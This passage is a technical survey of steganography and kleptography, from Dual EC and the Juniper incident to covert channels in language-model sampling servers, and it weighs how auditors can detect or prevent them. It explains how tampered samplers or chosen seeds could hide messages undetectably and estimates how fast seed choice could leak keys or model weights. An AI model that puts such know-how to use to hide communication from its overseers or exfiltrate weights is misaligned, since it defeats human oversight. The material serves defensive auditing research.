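**An unchanged distribution.** The proofs describe ideal programs, and a real program may depart from them. Gaure and colleagues found that their own scheme, which only approximately preserved the distribution, left visible statistical traces until it carried less than half a bit per token, and some irregularity remained even then. Bai and colleagues point out that earlier schemes became detectable because they reused the same random numbers. Preserving the distribution therefore takes care, but these examples don't show that it is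 impossible, since the later schemes were designed to correct such faults.

Whether a signal is detectable also depends on what the auditor knows about the honest distribution. Gaure and colleagues consider it pessimistic to assume that the auditor has the exact model and settings, because a censor who knew that much would probably already know about the hidden messages. But an AI company checking its own servers already has both. The proofs for schemes like Meteor cover such an auditor, while a sender who relies on the auditor not having the model has no such protection.

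Public-key cryptography partly solves the problem of agreeing on a key when the sender and receiver have never been in contact. The receiver can publish a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages but that does not help decrypt them. Hopper and colleagues remark that one of their constructions extends to the public-key setting. Backes and Cachin's *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks* develops the theory for wardens who also interfere with messages.

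The sender still has to know which public key to use, and the overhead may be high. Kaptchuk and colleagues found it prohibitive when they tried a classical public-key scheme with generative models, although they suggest using the scheme just once, to send a key for a faster system. *Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange* (Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2026) studies key exchange between AI agents that belong to different parties. The need for a shared key matters little for an intruder with an outside partner, as in Rinberg and colleagues' threat model, because the two can agree on a key before the break-in.

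The assumption that an auditor sees only outputs is the easiest for a defender to attack. Oxford Sparks' *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications*, an announcement of the coupling result, includes a warning that someone could find a steganography app on the user's phone. On a server, an auditor could find altered sampling code or a stored key, and no theorem about the text would protect the sender from that.

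Rinberg and colleagues write that any attempt to hide information must deviate from expected model behaviour. This is compatible with the possibility theorem because the two statements concern different auditors. An auditor who sees only the text can compare it only with the expected distribution, which the sender can match perfectly. An auditor who also has the recorded seed can replay the draw to see which token it should have produced, and so can catch a different choice even if it is statistically ordinary.

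A warden can also intervene without detecting anything. Hopper and colleagues point out that he could replace every message with a new draw from the same source. This destroys any hidden content, even if it was encoded to survive limited rewording. In an AI service, a trusted machine could discard the suspect server's answer and generate another. This would take as much computation as the original answer, so the company might as well serve customers from the trusted machine.

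Nobody has proved that **one-way functions** exist. A proof would also show that P and NP differ, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Proofs for schemes with short keys depend on the assumption that one-way functions do exist, and Bai and colleagues state it openly when they assume that pseudorandom generators exist. Hopper and colleagues also assume that access to the honest source does not help the warden break the cryptography. For text from a language model, this means that the model's answers must not help the auditor break the cipher.

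The guarantee is conditional because no one has proved that one-way functions exist, but the missing proof gives an auditor no method for finding a message. If one-way functions did not exist, digital signatures and ordinary encryption with short keys would fail as well. Even then, a sender and receiver with a long enough one-time pad could still hide messages with perfect security.

### Undetectable, unreadable and deniable

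A message is unreadable if an outsider who knows it exists can't learn what it says. Ordinary encryption makes messages unreadable but usually doesn't try to hide that they exist. Kaptchuk and colleagues note that traffic from encrypted messaging systems is easy to recognise, so a repressive government can block it or treat its use as suspicious. In Hopper and colleagues' version of the prisoners' problem, the warden sends both prisoners to solitary confinement as soon as he detects a code, whether or not he can break it.

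Under their definition, an undetectable message is also unreadable, because if the warden could tell two hidden messages apart, at least one of them would have to look different from honest output. An unreadable message can still be detectable. A message can also be hidden without being secure in either sense. For example, plain text written into a photograph's colour values stays hidden only as long as nobody looks there.

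Deniability concerns what happens after suspicion has arisen. In private messaging, a conversation is deniable if its records can't convince a third party that it took place. Undetectable steganography gives the sender similar protection as long as the accuser has only the text, since an honest source could have produced it just as easily. That protection weakens if the accuser finds the key. If a 256-bit key turns 1,000 apparently random coin flips into a readable paragraph, the sender would have a hard time explaining it, because there are far too few keys of that length for this to happen by chance.

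With a one-time pad, the same discovery is much weaker evidence. For any sequence of flips and any message of the same length, exactly one pad decodes the flips into that message. An accuser could therefore construct a pad that decodes innocent flips into a confession, and a guilty sender could construct one that produces a harmless message. A court would have to ask where the pad came from and who had it before the flips appeared.

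If no test on the text can distinguish a covert sender from an ordinary server, an honest company under suspicion can't use its text to clear itself. It would need evidence of how it generated the text, such as the sampling code it ran and the seeds it used.

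## Tampered implementations that leak secrets

Simmons's prisoners knowingly hide messages, but in 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described devices that hide them without their owners' knowledge. Such a device produces valid keys, signatures or ciphertexts (encrypted messages), but the random values inside them also convey the owner's secret key to the manufacturer. Young and Yung named the subject kleptography in 1997. Yeh (2025) surveys the field in *SoK* and describes its common goal as embedding covert capabilities in cryptographic products that still appear to work normally.

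Young and Yung were thinking of Capstone, a US encryption technology that customers had to trust without seeing its internal design. They showed how such a device could leak keys from several standard systems, including RSA, ElGamal and the DSA. Desmedt had conceded that a sender can hide a little information in a public key, though only once. That can be enough for a kleptographic device, because a tampered RSA device can generate a public key from which only the manufacturer can work out the private key.

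### A leak that only the manufacturer can read

Young and Yung's device encrypts the leak using public-key cryptography. It contains only the manufacturer's public key, which cannot decrypt the leak, and the private key never leaves the manufacturer. A cruder device would encrypt the leak with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone who took one of these devices apart could then extract the key and read the leaks from every device that shared it, including leaks recorded years earlier.

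Someone who takes the device apart therefore finds proof of the tampering but can't read what it leaked. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz point out in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* that the discovery doesn't help against other systems running the same software either. In *Algorithm substitution attacks*, Hodges and Stebila (2021) constructed two such attacks on ordinary encryption that remain undetectable or unexploitable even to someone who knows the embedded key. When the attack is undetectable, an investigator who has opened one tampered device still can't tell from the outputs which other devices were tampered with.

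After Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency, *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) called it naive to dismiss kleptography as far-fetched, as some cryptographers had done. The paper acknowledged having no evidence that any agency used such attacks to read encrypted internet traffic. The best-known suspected case of kleptography is Dual EC DRBG, a standardised random number generator.

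### Two games

Bellare and colleagues studied symmetric encryption, in which the sender and receiver share one secret key. In an algorithm substitution attack, the attacker replaces the honest encryption program with one that contains the attacker's own master key. The attacker then collects ciphertexts from the network and uses the master key to extract secrets from them.

If the tampered program were unrestricted, nothing could stop the attack, because the program could send the user's key, encrypted under the master key, in place of the message. But the receiver would notice that the message didn't decrypt. Bellare and colleagues therefore assume that everything the tampered program produces decrypts correctly with the ordinary decryption program, a condition they call decryptability. They treat it as the minimum an attacker must meet to avoid detection.

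Two games then measure how well the attack works. In the detection game, a hidden coin toss selects either the honest program or the tampered one. The users' test can obtain the users' keys, choose any messages and see the resulting ciphertexts, but it doesn't have the master key. It then outputs a guess about which program produced the ciphertexts. Its advantage runs from 0 to 1, as in Hopper and colleagues' game, and the tampering is undetectable if every practical test has a negligible advantage. This auditor is stronger than the prisoners' warden in one respect, because it has the users' secret keys.

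In the surveillance game, the attacker has the master key but not the users' keys, and has to make the same guess. An encryption scheme resists substitution if the attacker's advantage is small for every possible tampered version of it. This is a stronger requirement than keeping the messages secret, because an attacker who can't tell whether the tampered program is running can't have learned anything from its output.

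### Randomised encryption can leak undetectably

Most encryption uses randomness to give a repeated message a different ciphertext each time, so that an eavesdropper won't notice the repetition. Many standard schemes start each message with a random number called an initialisation vector, often 128 bits long, and send it openly. The specification may require this number to be random, but nobody can confirm that by looking at it. In 2003 Goh, Boneh, Pinkas and Golle suggested putting an encrypted key in such a number to add hidden key recovery to common internet protocols.

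Bellare and colleagues prove this in their first two theorems for schemes whose ciphertexts reveal the initialisation vector. In the first theorem, a test that examines q users' keys has an advantage of at most q²/2^n, where n is the vector's length in bits, plus the advantage of an attack on a standard cipher. With a million keys and a 128-bit vector, the first term is about 3 × 10^−27. The second is negligible if the cipher is sound, so a test that could expose the tampering would also break the cipher.

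The third theorem covers schemes that don't reveal their random numbers. It applies to any randomised scheme that keeps no memory between messages and gives different ciphertexts for different random numbers. The tampered program leaks one bit of the user's key per message, so a 128-bit key takes 128 messages, and the attacker doesn't need to influence what the user writes. If the scheme uses r random bits per message, a test on q messages has an advantage of at most q/2^d, where d = 2^r, again plus a term for breaking standard cryptography. With only seven random bits per message and a million messages, the first term is about 3 × 10^−33.

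The bound is this small because the master key divides a message's possible ciphertexts into two groups, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. The division looks random to anyone without the key, and each ciphertext remains almost exactly as likely as before. The tampered output differs from honest output only because all the possible ciphertexts might fall into the wrong group. Seven random bits give 128 possible ciphertexts, so the probability of this is 1 in 2^128.

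These theorems assume an auditor with limited computing power who sees the program's inputs and outputs, but not its code, random numbers or timing. In two of the three cases, they also assume that the auditor doesn't interfere with the program's memory. The simplest attack in the paper leaks the key in the first message and must store a record that it has done so. If someone resets the machine, the same initialisation vector appears again, which would almost never happen with an untampered program. Hodges and Stebila found that simple tests of this kind expose many published attacks. But the second attack by Bellare and colleagues needs no memory, and a reset exposes it only if the machine also reuses its random numbers.

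### One valid output leaves nothing to choose

By contrast, the fourth theorem shows that the attacker's advantage in the surveillance game is exactly zero for schemes with unique ciphertexts. In such a scheme, for any given key, message, accompanying data and state of the decryption program, at most one ciphertext decrypts to that message.

This is because whatever the tampered program sends has to decrypt to the user's message. Only one ciphertext does, and the honest program would have sent the same one. The result holds however much computing power the attacker has, and the auditor only has to notice when a message fails to decrypt.

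A deterministic honest program, meaning one that always gives the same output for the same input, isn't enough to give a scheme this property, because other ciphertexts might still decrypt to the same message. Similarly, an ElGamal signer who promises to derive k by a fixed rule could secretly use another k. Bellare and colleagues sum up their findings as "the danger of choice" and warn that when standards leave details open, such as the amount of padding added to a message, an attacker can use them to hide data.

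### Substitution attacks are a form of steganography

A tampered encryption program sends a secret by hiding it in innocent-looking output, using a key shared with the recipient. Steganography works the same way, and Sebastian Berndt and Maciej Liśkiewicz proved in 2017 that the two problems are equivalent. They treated an honest program's ciphertexts as the innocent source. Any secure steganographic system for that source gives an undetectable substitution attack, and any successful substitution attack gives a secure steganographic system.

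Results about one problem therefore carry over to the other. Steganography is impossible in a source with no entropy, so the attacker learns nothing from a scheme with unique ciphertexts. Berndt and Liśkiewicz also carried over a limit on capacity, showing that an attack that works on every encryption scheme, without using the structure of any particular one, can leak only a few bits per ciphertext. The number of bits grows with the logarithm of the security parameter, which is roughly the key length. Simmons's narrowband channel has a similar limit because each additional bit doubles the signer's work.

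A server that samples tokens is also a randomised program. If a tampered server samples from the same distribution as an honest one, a copy of the model helps an auditor find the leak no more than the users' keys help in the detection game.

The limit of a few bits per output does not protect against tampered sampling software either. That limit assumes an attacker who treats the program as a black box. The sampling software has the exact probability of every token, so only the entropy of the text limits how much it can leak.

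The equivalence doesn't cover an auditor who can replay the draw with the recorded seed, because the detection game never reveals the random numbers. For this auditor, an answer is much like a message with a unique ciphertext, except that someone has to recompute the answer on purpose, whereas the receiver of a ciphertext checks it automatically by decrypting it.

### The price of unique outputs

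An encryption scheme with unique ciphertexts still has to make repeated messages look different. It does this by counting messages instead of drawing random numbers, so the sender and receiver both have to keep count. This suits a reliable connection on which messages arrive in order. Bellare and colleagues show how to convert widely used schemes such as GCM without making them much slower. They add that deterministic software is easier to test and needs no new random numbers once it has a key. The key itself must still be generated at random, and the theorem assumes that this was done honestly.

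The guarantee covers only the encryption program. Armour and Poettering, in *Subverting Decryption in AEAD*, attack the decryption program of AEAD, the usual modern type of encryption, which also detects altered messages. Their tampered program leaks the user's key through its decisions to accept or reject messages, even in schemes that earlier researchers had thought resistant because their ciphertexts are unique. Colombo and Vizár (2025) prove that no symmetric scheme can by itself withstand a substitution attack coordinated with the theft of keys by other means.

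Decryptability is also a strong assumption. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz describe a tampered program that misbehaves only when it receives one particular message, known to the attacker, out of an enormous number of possible messages. Honest users would almost never send that message, so neither daily use nor random testing would reveal the fault. A language model service is especially exposed to such a trigger because strangers can submit any prompt.

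### Reverse firewalls

When a protocol needs randomness, a second machine can supply some of it. The reverse firewall, which Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz introduced in 2015, does this to protect a computer's owner from the computer itself, whereas an ordinary firewall protects the computer from outsiders. It sits between the computer and the network and re-randomises outgoing messages, replacing the random part of each one without changing its meaning.

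ElGamal encryption, one of their building blocks, allows this. With a public key y = g^x mod p, the sender encrypts a message m by picking a random k and sending the pair

(g^k, m·y^k) mod p.

The firewall picks its own random number j and multiplies the two halves by g^j and y^j. The result, (g^(k+j), m·y^(k+j)), is another valid encryption of m. With the small numbers from the signature example, p = 11, g = 2, x = 3 and y = 8, and with m = 5, a computer that picks k = 4 sends (5, 9). A firewall that picks j = 3 turns this into (7, 10), which also decrypts to 5. Even if the computer chose k to convey a secret, k + j is random because j is, so the new pair no longer carries the secret.

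The firewall did this without knowing the message or the secret key x. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz emphasise that it isn't a trusted party in the usual sense, since it sees only what anyone on the network could see. The protocol must be secure without the firewall if the computer works correctly. An employer can place several firewalls from different suppliers in a row, and the user is safe if any one of them, or the computer, works correctly. Desmedt's active warden also added outside randomness, but the new definition covers a much wider range of protocols.

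A good firewall resists exfiltration, meaning that it stops data from leaking out. To test this, an attacker designs a tampered computer and then tries to tell whether the messages leaving the firewall come from that computer or from an honest one. The firewall passes if the attacker can't do better than guess. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz show how to convert any protocol into one that does the same job and has firewalls that stop leaks to eavesdroppers.

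A reverse firewall adds a machine to the path of every message and often requires a new protocol, because not every message can be re-randomised. The firewall must also control when messages leave, or the computer could signal through delays. Many later results also depend on the tampered device still carrying out the protocol's normal function, which *Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs* (Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen) says researchers typically assume.

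A more basic limit is that a firewall can't always stop leaks to the intended receiver. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz note that if a protocol is meant to let the sender deliver a message of their choice, a firewall can't keep it working and also stop the sender from telling the receiver something. In one standard case, doing both is provably impossible. An AI service has a similar problem when the suspected partner is a customer, because the customer is supposed to receive the answer. Text also lacks an operation like multiplying by g^j and y^j. A machine can reword an answer, but it can't prove that the new wording keeps the meaning and removes every hidden bit.

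### Testing the parts separately

The third theorem shows that testing a whole randomised program can't rule out tampering. In 2016, Alexander Russell, Qiang Tang, Moti Yung and Hong-Sheng Zhou proposed dividing the program into parts that a tester can examine separately. They assumed that the attacker could supply every part, including the key generator, which earlier work had assumed to be untampered.

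The main division is between the part that produces random numbers and the part that uses them. The second part is deterministic, so each input has one correct output, and a tester can check the actual output against it. If the part gives wrong outputs on 1% of inputs, the chance that 1,000 random tests all miss the fault is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. Even after passing many such tests, it may still be wrong on very rare inputs. These errors do little harm if the inputs in real use are as random as those in the test, but a lot of harm if the attacker can choose the inputs.

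The part that produces random numbers is harder to test, because there is no single correct output. A tester can check for repeats, but a carefully biased generator will pass. In *Generic Semantic Security against a Kleptographic Adversary*, Russell, Tang and colleagues combine the outputs of two generators with a hash function, which scrambles its input thoroughly. One generator could steer the combined number only if it had access to the other's output, so keeping the two apart prevents this, even if the same attacker built both. The method gives secure randomised encryption, which earlier results had achieved only with trusted components or against a weaker attacker.

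This security requires a more rigid design. The generators must have no way to communicate, and someone trustworthy has to connect the parts. Several of the 2016 constructions need only a single laboratory test before use, but the signature scheme requires a tester who also reads the messages exchanged in actual use.

A sampling server consists of the model, the random number generator and a short program that picks the token. The program is easy to test because the probabilities and the random number together determine the token. The model is harder to test because its outputs differ slightly between computers even when nobody has tampered with it. Neither test helps if the server later runs different code.

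### What reading the code adds

An attack that is undetectable in the detection game is hidden only from tests that treat the program as a black box. An auditor who reads the code can look for an embedded key or for random numbers chosen using secret data. Bellare and colleagues accept this and describe the aim of an undetectable attack as forcing users to reverse-engineer the software. Reading the code can also reveal rare triggers that random testing would miss, and one careful reading can serve everyone who runs the same program.

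In practice, an inspector can easily miss tampering. Bellare and colleagues consider substitution attacks plausible even in open-source software, because libraries such as OpenSSL are very complex and few experts review them. Hardware is harder to inspect, since manufacturers often shield chips to protect the secrets inside.

Even a perfect inspection of source code can miss a leak. A program called a compiler translates source code into the machine instructions that a computer runs, and a tampered compiler can add a leak that appears nowhere in the source. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserted a back door into a login program. When used to compile a clean copy of the compiler's own source code, it produced another tampered compiler, so reading the source of both programs would not have revealed the tampering.

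An attacker can also alter a system after the code is compiled. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz mention that the National Security Agency intercepted hardware on its way to customers and tampered with it. An intruder on a server can replace a program after the audit, or change it in memory while it runs, which leaves the approved file on disk unchanged. Customers of a remote AI service can't see which program is running, so published sampling code shows them only what the provider says it uses.

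Some processors can sign a statement of which program they loaded, a technique called remote attestation. This lets an outsider compare the loaded program with the inspected one, but the outsider must trust the processor's manufacturer, the party Young and Yung suspected. Attestation also can't show that the program's inputs hadn't been tampered with. An unmodified sampler will turn a seed into tokens even if an attacker chose the seed.

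## Tampered generators and chosen seeds

An attacker can control the random numbers without changing the sampling software, either by tampering with the pseudorandom generator or by choosing the seed. The best-documented suspect generator is Dual EC DRBG (Dual EC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included in a standard in June 2006.

### Two constants with a hidden relation

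The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the design for Dual EC. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen describe it in *Dual EC* (2015) as thousands of times slower than the alternatives, which gave users little reason to choose it. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, pointed out a more serious problem: Dual EC relies on two fixed public constants, P and Q, and whoever chose them could have picked values that made the output predictable.

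Like other pseudorandom generators, Dual EC keeps a secret number, its state, which changes at every step. It uses two points on an elliptic curve, P to compute the next state and Q to compute the output. An elliptic curve is a set of points with its own arithmetic, but powers of whole numbers illustrate the idea equally well. With the small values from the signature example, p = 11, Q = 2 and P = 8, a generator in state s outputs 2^s mod 11 and moves to state 8^s mod 11. From state 2, it outputs 4, moves to state 9 and then outputs 6.

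The hidden relation is that 8 = 2^3. Someone who knows the exponent 3 can raise the first output, 4, to the third power. This gives 64, which leaves a remainder of 9 after division by 11, and 9 is the generator's new secret state. All later outputs follow from it. In general, if P = Q^d, then

(Q^s)^d = (Q^d)^s = P^s (mod p)

so d turns any output into the next state.

With numbers of realistic size, nobody has a feasible way to find d from P and Q, but a designer can easily pick d first and compute a matching pair. The constants then work like the public key in Young and Yung's devices, and the manufacturer keeps d as the private key. Some d exists for every such pair, which is why Bernstein and colleagues say that Dual EC is certain to have a "skeleton key", though whether anyone has it is disputed.

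The standard dropped 16 bits from each output, but this made prediction only slightly harder, because the holder of d has at most 65,536 possibilities to try. Bernstein and colleagues summarise a 2014 experiment in which they and others tested the attack in practice. They didn't know the d for the official constants, so they replaced them with a pair of their own in several widely used encryption libraries. A cluster of 16 processors then recovered the generator's state from secure web connections, taking a few seconds in the easiest cases and about three hours in a harder one.

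### Why the output passes tests

Statistical tests look for patterns in the output, but the relation between P and Q produces none that a tester can detect without d. Only someone who already knows d can see that one output determines the next.

Dual EC also had a small bias that tests could detect, separate from its back door. The cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen reported the bias to NIST in March 2006, and two researchers in Eindhoven published a stronger attack in May. NIST issued the standard in June without correcting the bias. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the obvious correction was to output far fewer bits at each step, which would also have closed the back door.

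A more careful designer could have avoided the bias and kept the back door. *The Twisted Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator* (Mui, Tang and Walsh, 2025), a student project at MIT, presents a variant of Dual EC that can have a back door and is still pseudorandom under suitable assumptions. An outsider's tests would not expose the back door, however much output they covered.

In 2015 Yevgeniy Dodis and four colleagues developed a general theory of this idea. They defined a backdoored generator as one whose output passes every efficient randomness test run without the secret key, while the key holder can predict the output or distinguish it from random numbers. They proved that such generators exist if and only if there is public-key encryption whose ciphertexts look random. Cryptographers believe they already have such encryption, which would mean that generators other than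 Dual EC can be backdoored too.

Dodis and colleagues also asked whether users could protect themselves by scrambling a suspect generator's output with a hash function. An attacker who knows the function in advance can design a generator whose back door survives it. Scrambling can work if it includes a random value that the user picks after the attacker has committed to a design, just as the suspected party must commit first in Desmedt's protocol. However, the proofs need strong assumptions about the hash function.

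### What is known about intent

In emails from October 2004, which became public ten years later, NIST's John Kelsey asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the design at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was "in essence" the public key for some random private key. That private key would be the secret that Shumow and Ferguson later warned about. Johnson added that Q could be generated another way, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Bernstein and colleagues say the alternative would have made it much harder for the designers to know d.

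After the 2007 warning, NIST kept Dual EC in the standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. The standard explained how users could make their own constants but advised against it, and only products that used the official constants could get government certification.

In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. In December Reuters reported that the agency had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator. NIST advised against using Dual EC soon after the first reports, removed it from its draft guidance in April 2014 and finalized the removal in 2015.

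Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said that the agency wanted the generator in the standard for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and did not object to other users picking other constants. Bernstein and colleagues note that the NSA has not publicly explained the certification rule, the payment or its instruction to Johnson. Nobody has published d, so the case against the agency rests on documents and circumstantial evidence, but users of a random number standard should not have to trust that its authors discarded such a key.

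### Someone changes the lock

In 2008, the network equipment company Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the operating system of a line of devices that encrypt traffic between offices. Juniper replaced the official Q with its own, which protects customers only if nobody knows the matching d. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reports that Juniper never showed how it had made its Q.

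Juniper also said that a second generator processed the output of Dual EC before it left the device. This would have hidden the numbers that a holder of d needs. Checkoway and colleagues reconstructed the program from dozens of released versions and found that the second generator never ran. Two parts of the program used the same counter, so the loop that should have started the second generator ended before its first pass. The laboratory that certified the product missed the fault, as did several experienced researchers who already suspected one.

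In 2012 someone gained access to Juniper's source code and replaced Q. The intruder had to change little more than this constant and the expected answer in a self-test. The change shifted the ability to decrypt customers' traffic from anyone who knew the d for Juniper's Q to anyone who knew the d for the new one. Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code, and its first repair only restored its own Q. Checkoway and colleagues bought a device, installed a Q for which they knew d, and decrypted test connections, confirming that the attack worked.

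Checkoway and colleagues contrast this with earlier failures of random number generators, which left visible signs. For example, researchers discovered a flaw in the Debian operating system's generator by observing its output. The altered versions of ScreenOS appear to have produced output indistinguishable from that of earlier versions, so no measurement could have revealed the change. Someone who compared the program with an approved copy could have noticed the change, but could not have told which of the two constants was safe.

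It is still unclear who was responsible. SecurityWeek reports that Juniper told members of Congress it had added Dual EC at a customer's request, but did not name the customer. According to a 2021 Bloomberg article reproduced on the BreachExchange mailing list, the Pentagon had tied some contracts to the algorithm, and a hacking group linked to the Chinese government made the 2012 change. If this account is right, the Chinese government benefited from a weakness that had also served US interests. Bloomberg relied on unnamed employees, two people involved in the investigation and an internal document.

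### Seeds with an explanation

In 2000 NIST published a set of standard elliptic curves, which now protect much of the web's traffic. Each curve came with a number called a seed, which a hash function turned into one of the numbers that define the curve. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the NSA supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification".

The hash function prevented the NSA from picking a weak curve and working backwards to a seed. But if the agency secretly knew of a rare kind of weak curve, it could have tried one seed after another until the hash produced such a curve. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) analyses this kind of sabotage, in which the standard-setter has to publish supporting data, such as seeds, to persuade the public to accept the curve.

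Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, was said to have made the seeds in 1997 by hashing a joke sentence that he later forgot. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic found that the seeds actually came from drand48, a simple generator available on many computers, which had been started with the clock time. The program that chose the seeds took 20 bytes at a time from drand48 until it found a seed that gave an acceptable curve. For the widely used curve P-256, the starting time was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, confirmed the finding by writing his own version of the program (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026).

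The finding reduces suspicion because it limits how many seeds the NSA could have tried. Suppose the agency could pick any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable seeds that followed. Two years have about 63 million (roughly 2^26) seconds, so with 16 (2^4) seeds for each, the agency would have had about 2^30 combinations, which Valsorda describes as "barely 30 bits of freedom". The best-known theory of how the agency might have found a weak curve, which Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described in 2017, involved 70 bits. If hitting a weak curve takes about 2^70 tries, someone with 2^30 tries has roughly one chance in a trillion.

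About half of the seeds that meet the known criteria do not appear in the standard. Valsorda found no good reason for this, though his allowance of 16 candidates is meant to cover it. Thirty bits would also be enough to find a weakness shared by one curve in a billion, but a weakness that common would affect an enormous number of curves, and cryptographers have found no such weakness in 25 years of studying the curves.

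### Looking random and having a known origin

Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, says Dual EC gave people good reason to suspect the curves. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier stressed in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2023), when the origin of the seeds was still unknown, that the two cases are separate. But they overlap, because the common version of Dual EC runs on P-256 and uses that curve's standard starting point as P. The curve's seed now has a documented origin, but the constant Q still has none.

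Both numbers look random, and no test of the digits could have shown which of them was suspect. The seeds are now above suspicion because a short recipe reproduces them and leaves their author little room for choice. The recipe could be found only because drand48 is a poor generator with a small range of starting values, and people habitually take the starting value from the clock. If the NSA had used a strong generator with a long secret starting value and then lost that value, the seeds would have looked just as random, but nobody could have explained where they came from.

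Likewise, the seeds used to sample from a language model may pass every test for randomness and still be encrypted messages. An auditor needs to know how many different seeds the suspected sender could have used without breaking a rule that others can check. A server that always uses vLLM's default seed of 0 gives the sender no choice of seed, even though 0 does not look random.

### Generators in machine learning

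The generators in common AI software were built for speed and good statistics, not security. *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Mersenne Twister is used in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, and in Hugging Face's library. vLLM uses Philox. The Mersenne Twister passes most standard tests, but anyone who sees 624 complete outputs in a row can compute all the later ones. Philox and its relative Threefry were developed for large scientific simulations, where nobody is trying to predict the next number.

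In 2025 Jens Alich and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the seed study, published a cryptanalysis of Philox and Threefry. They reported practical attacks on both that take little computation, and proposed a secure replacement that would barely slow down AI workloads. These attacks don't create a covert channel, but the proofs that hidden messages are undetectable assume random numbers that pass every efficient test, so they would not cover a sender who relied on Philox for secrecy.

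Attackers can also use tampered randomness to make an AI system seem safer than it is. Pranav Dahiya, Ilia Shumailov and Ross Anderson studied randomised smoothing, a way to certify that small changes to an input, such as a few altered pixels, cannot change a model's answer. The method adds random noise to the input many times and counts how often the answer stays the same. Dahiya and colleagues could tamper with the noise to make the certificate overstate or understate the model's robustness by a factor of up to 81. NIST's recommended randomness tests did not detect the tampering.

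In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir considered a client who pays an outside company to train a classifier, for example one that decides on loans. The company plants a back door, so that anyone who knows the secret can change the decision by altering an application very slightly. In one of their constructions, the company uses the client's data and the agreed training method, and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses.

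Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an efficient inspector can't find this back door even with the complete model and the training data, assuming that a certain mathematical problem is hard. The proof covers one fairly simple learning method and does not extend to large language models. An auditor who repeated the training with the company's recorded random numbers would get exactly the same model, back door included, and the check would pass because the tampering took place before the first recorded step.

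### Recovering a seed from the text

Mächtle and colleagues showed that someone with a copy of the model can often work out the seed from the text alone, even if the deployer keeps no record of it. They generated 750 responses with six openly available models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, giving each response a different random 32-bit seed. When they knew the prompt, they recovered the exact seed for 84.5% of the responses, in an average of 34 seconds on one graphics processor.

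This is possible because a 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion values, few enough for a computer to consider them all. Each token rules out some seeds, so a long enough response normally fits just one. Predictable tokens rule out very few. The success rate was 97.3% for English news stories but only 56.7% for program code, where brackets, keywords and indentation leave the model few choices.

Mächtle and colleagues assume that the searcher knows the model, the type of generator and the sampling settings, and that nobody has reworded or shortened the text. They could often recover the seed without the prompt, but only from longer responses and with settings that kept word choice varied. The search failed every time at the lowest temperature they tried. They conclude that designers of hiding schemes should not rely on a secret prompt to protect a secret seed.

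The fastest search by Mächtle and colleagues took about 12 seconds for a 32-bit seed. A 64-bit seed has 4.3 billion times as many possible values, so the same search would take about 1,600 years on the same processor. They leave longer seeds to future work and suggest that a cleverer method might avoid trying every value, which seems plausible given the generators' known weaknesses.

Seed recovery can give an auditor a seed that the deployer didn't record or refuses to hand over. If no seed can explain a response, the auditor has some reason to suspect altered sampling code. But one failed recovery would prove little, because 116 of the 750 honest responses did not yield a unique seed within the time allowed.

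Mächtle and colleagues point out that a sender could use the seed itself as the hidden message, without modifying the software or the model's probabilities. Even an auditor who recovers the seed, and so holds the whole message, may be unable to recognise it. They assume that the sender has encrypted the message to look like a random number, as an honest server's seed does. The initialisation vectors in Bellare and colleagues' attacks present the same problem, because anyone can read the number but nobody can tell how the sender chose it.

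Auditors who collected many seeds would catch only a careless sender who repeated values or hid unencrypted text. Recomputing the responses wouldn't help them catch a careful one, because every token follows correctly from its seed.

Seed choice can carry at most 32 bits per response, however long the response is, whereas an altered sampler could use all the entropy in the text. At 32 bits per response, a 256-bit encryption key would take eight responses, and a terabyte of model weights would take 250 billion. Seed choice could therefore leak short secrets, but it would be a poor way to steal a large model.

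### Taking the choice away from the sender

No test can distinguish a chosen seed from a random one, so a defender has to prevent the suspected sender from choosing the seed. Rinberg and colleagues handle this by assuming a trusted generator. Cryptographers have several ways to replace some of that trust with evidence, but each leaves the sender some freedom or requires trust in something else.

**Committing in advance.** The deployer can pick one master seed, publish a hash of it before the service starts, and derive the seed of every response from the master seed and a serial number. The hash works like Desmedt's sealed envelope. When the deployer reveals the master seed to an auditor, the auditor can recompute the hash and all the derived seeds, then compare them with the published hash and the seeds the service used. The comparison will reveal any change to the seeds by an intruder who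 breaks in after publication.

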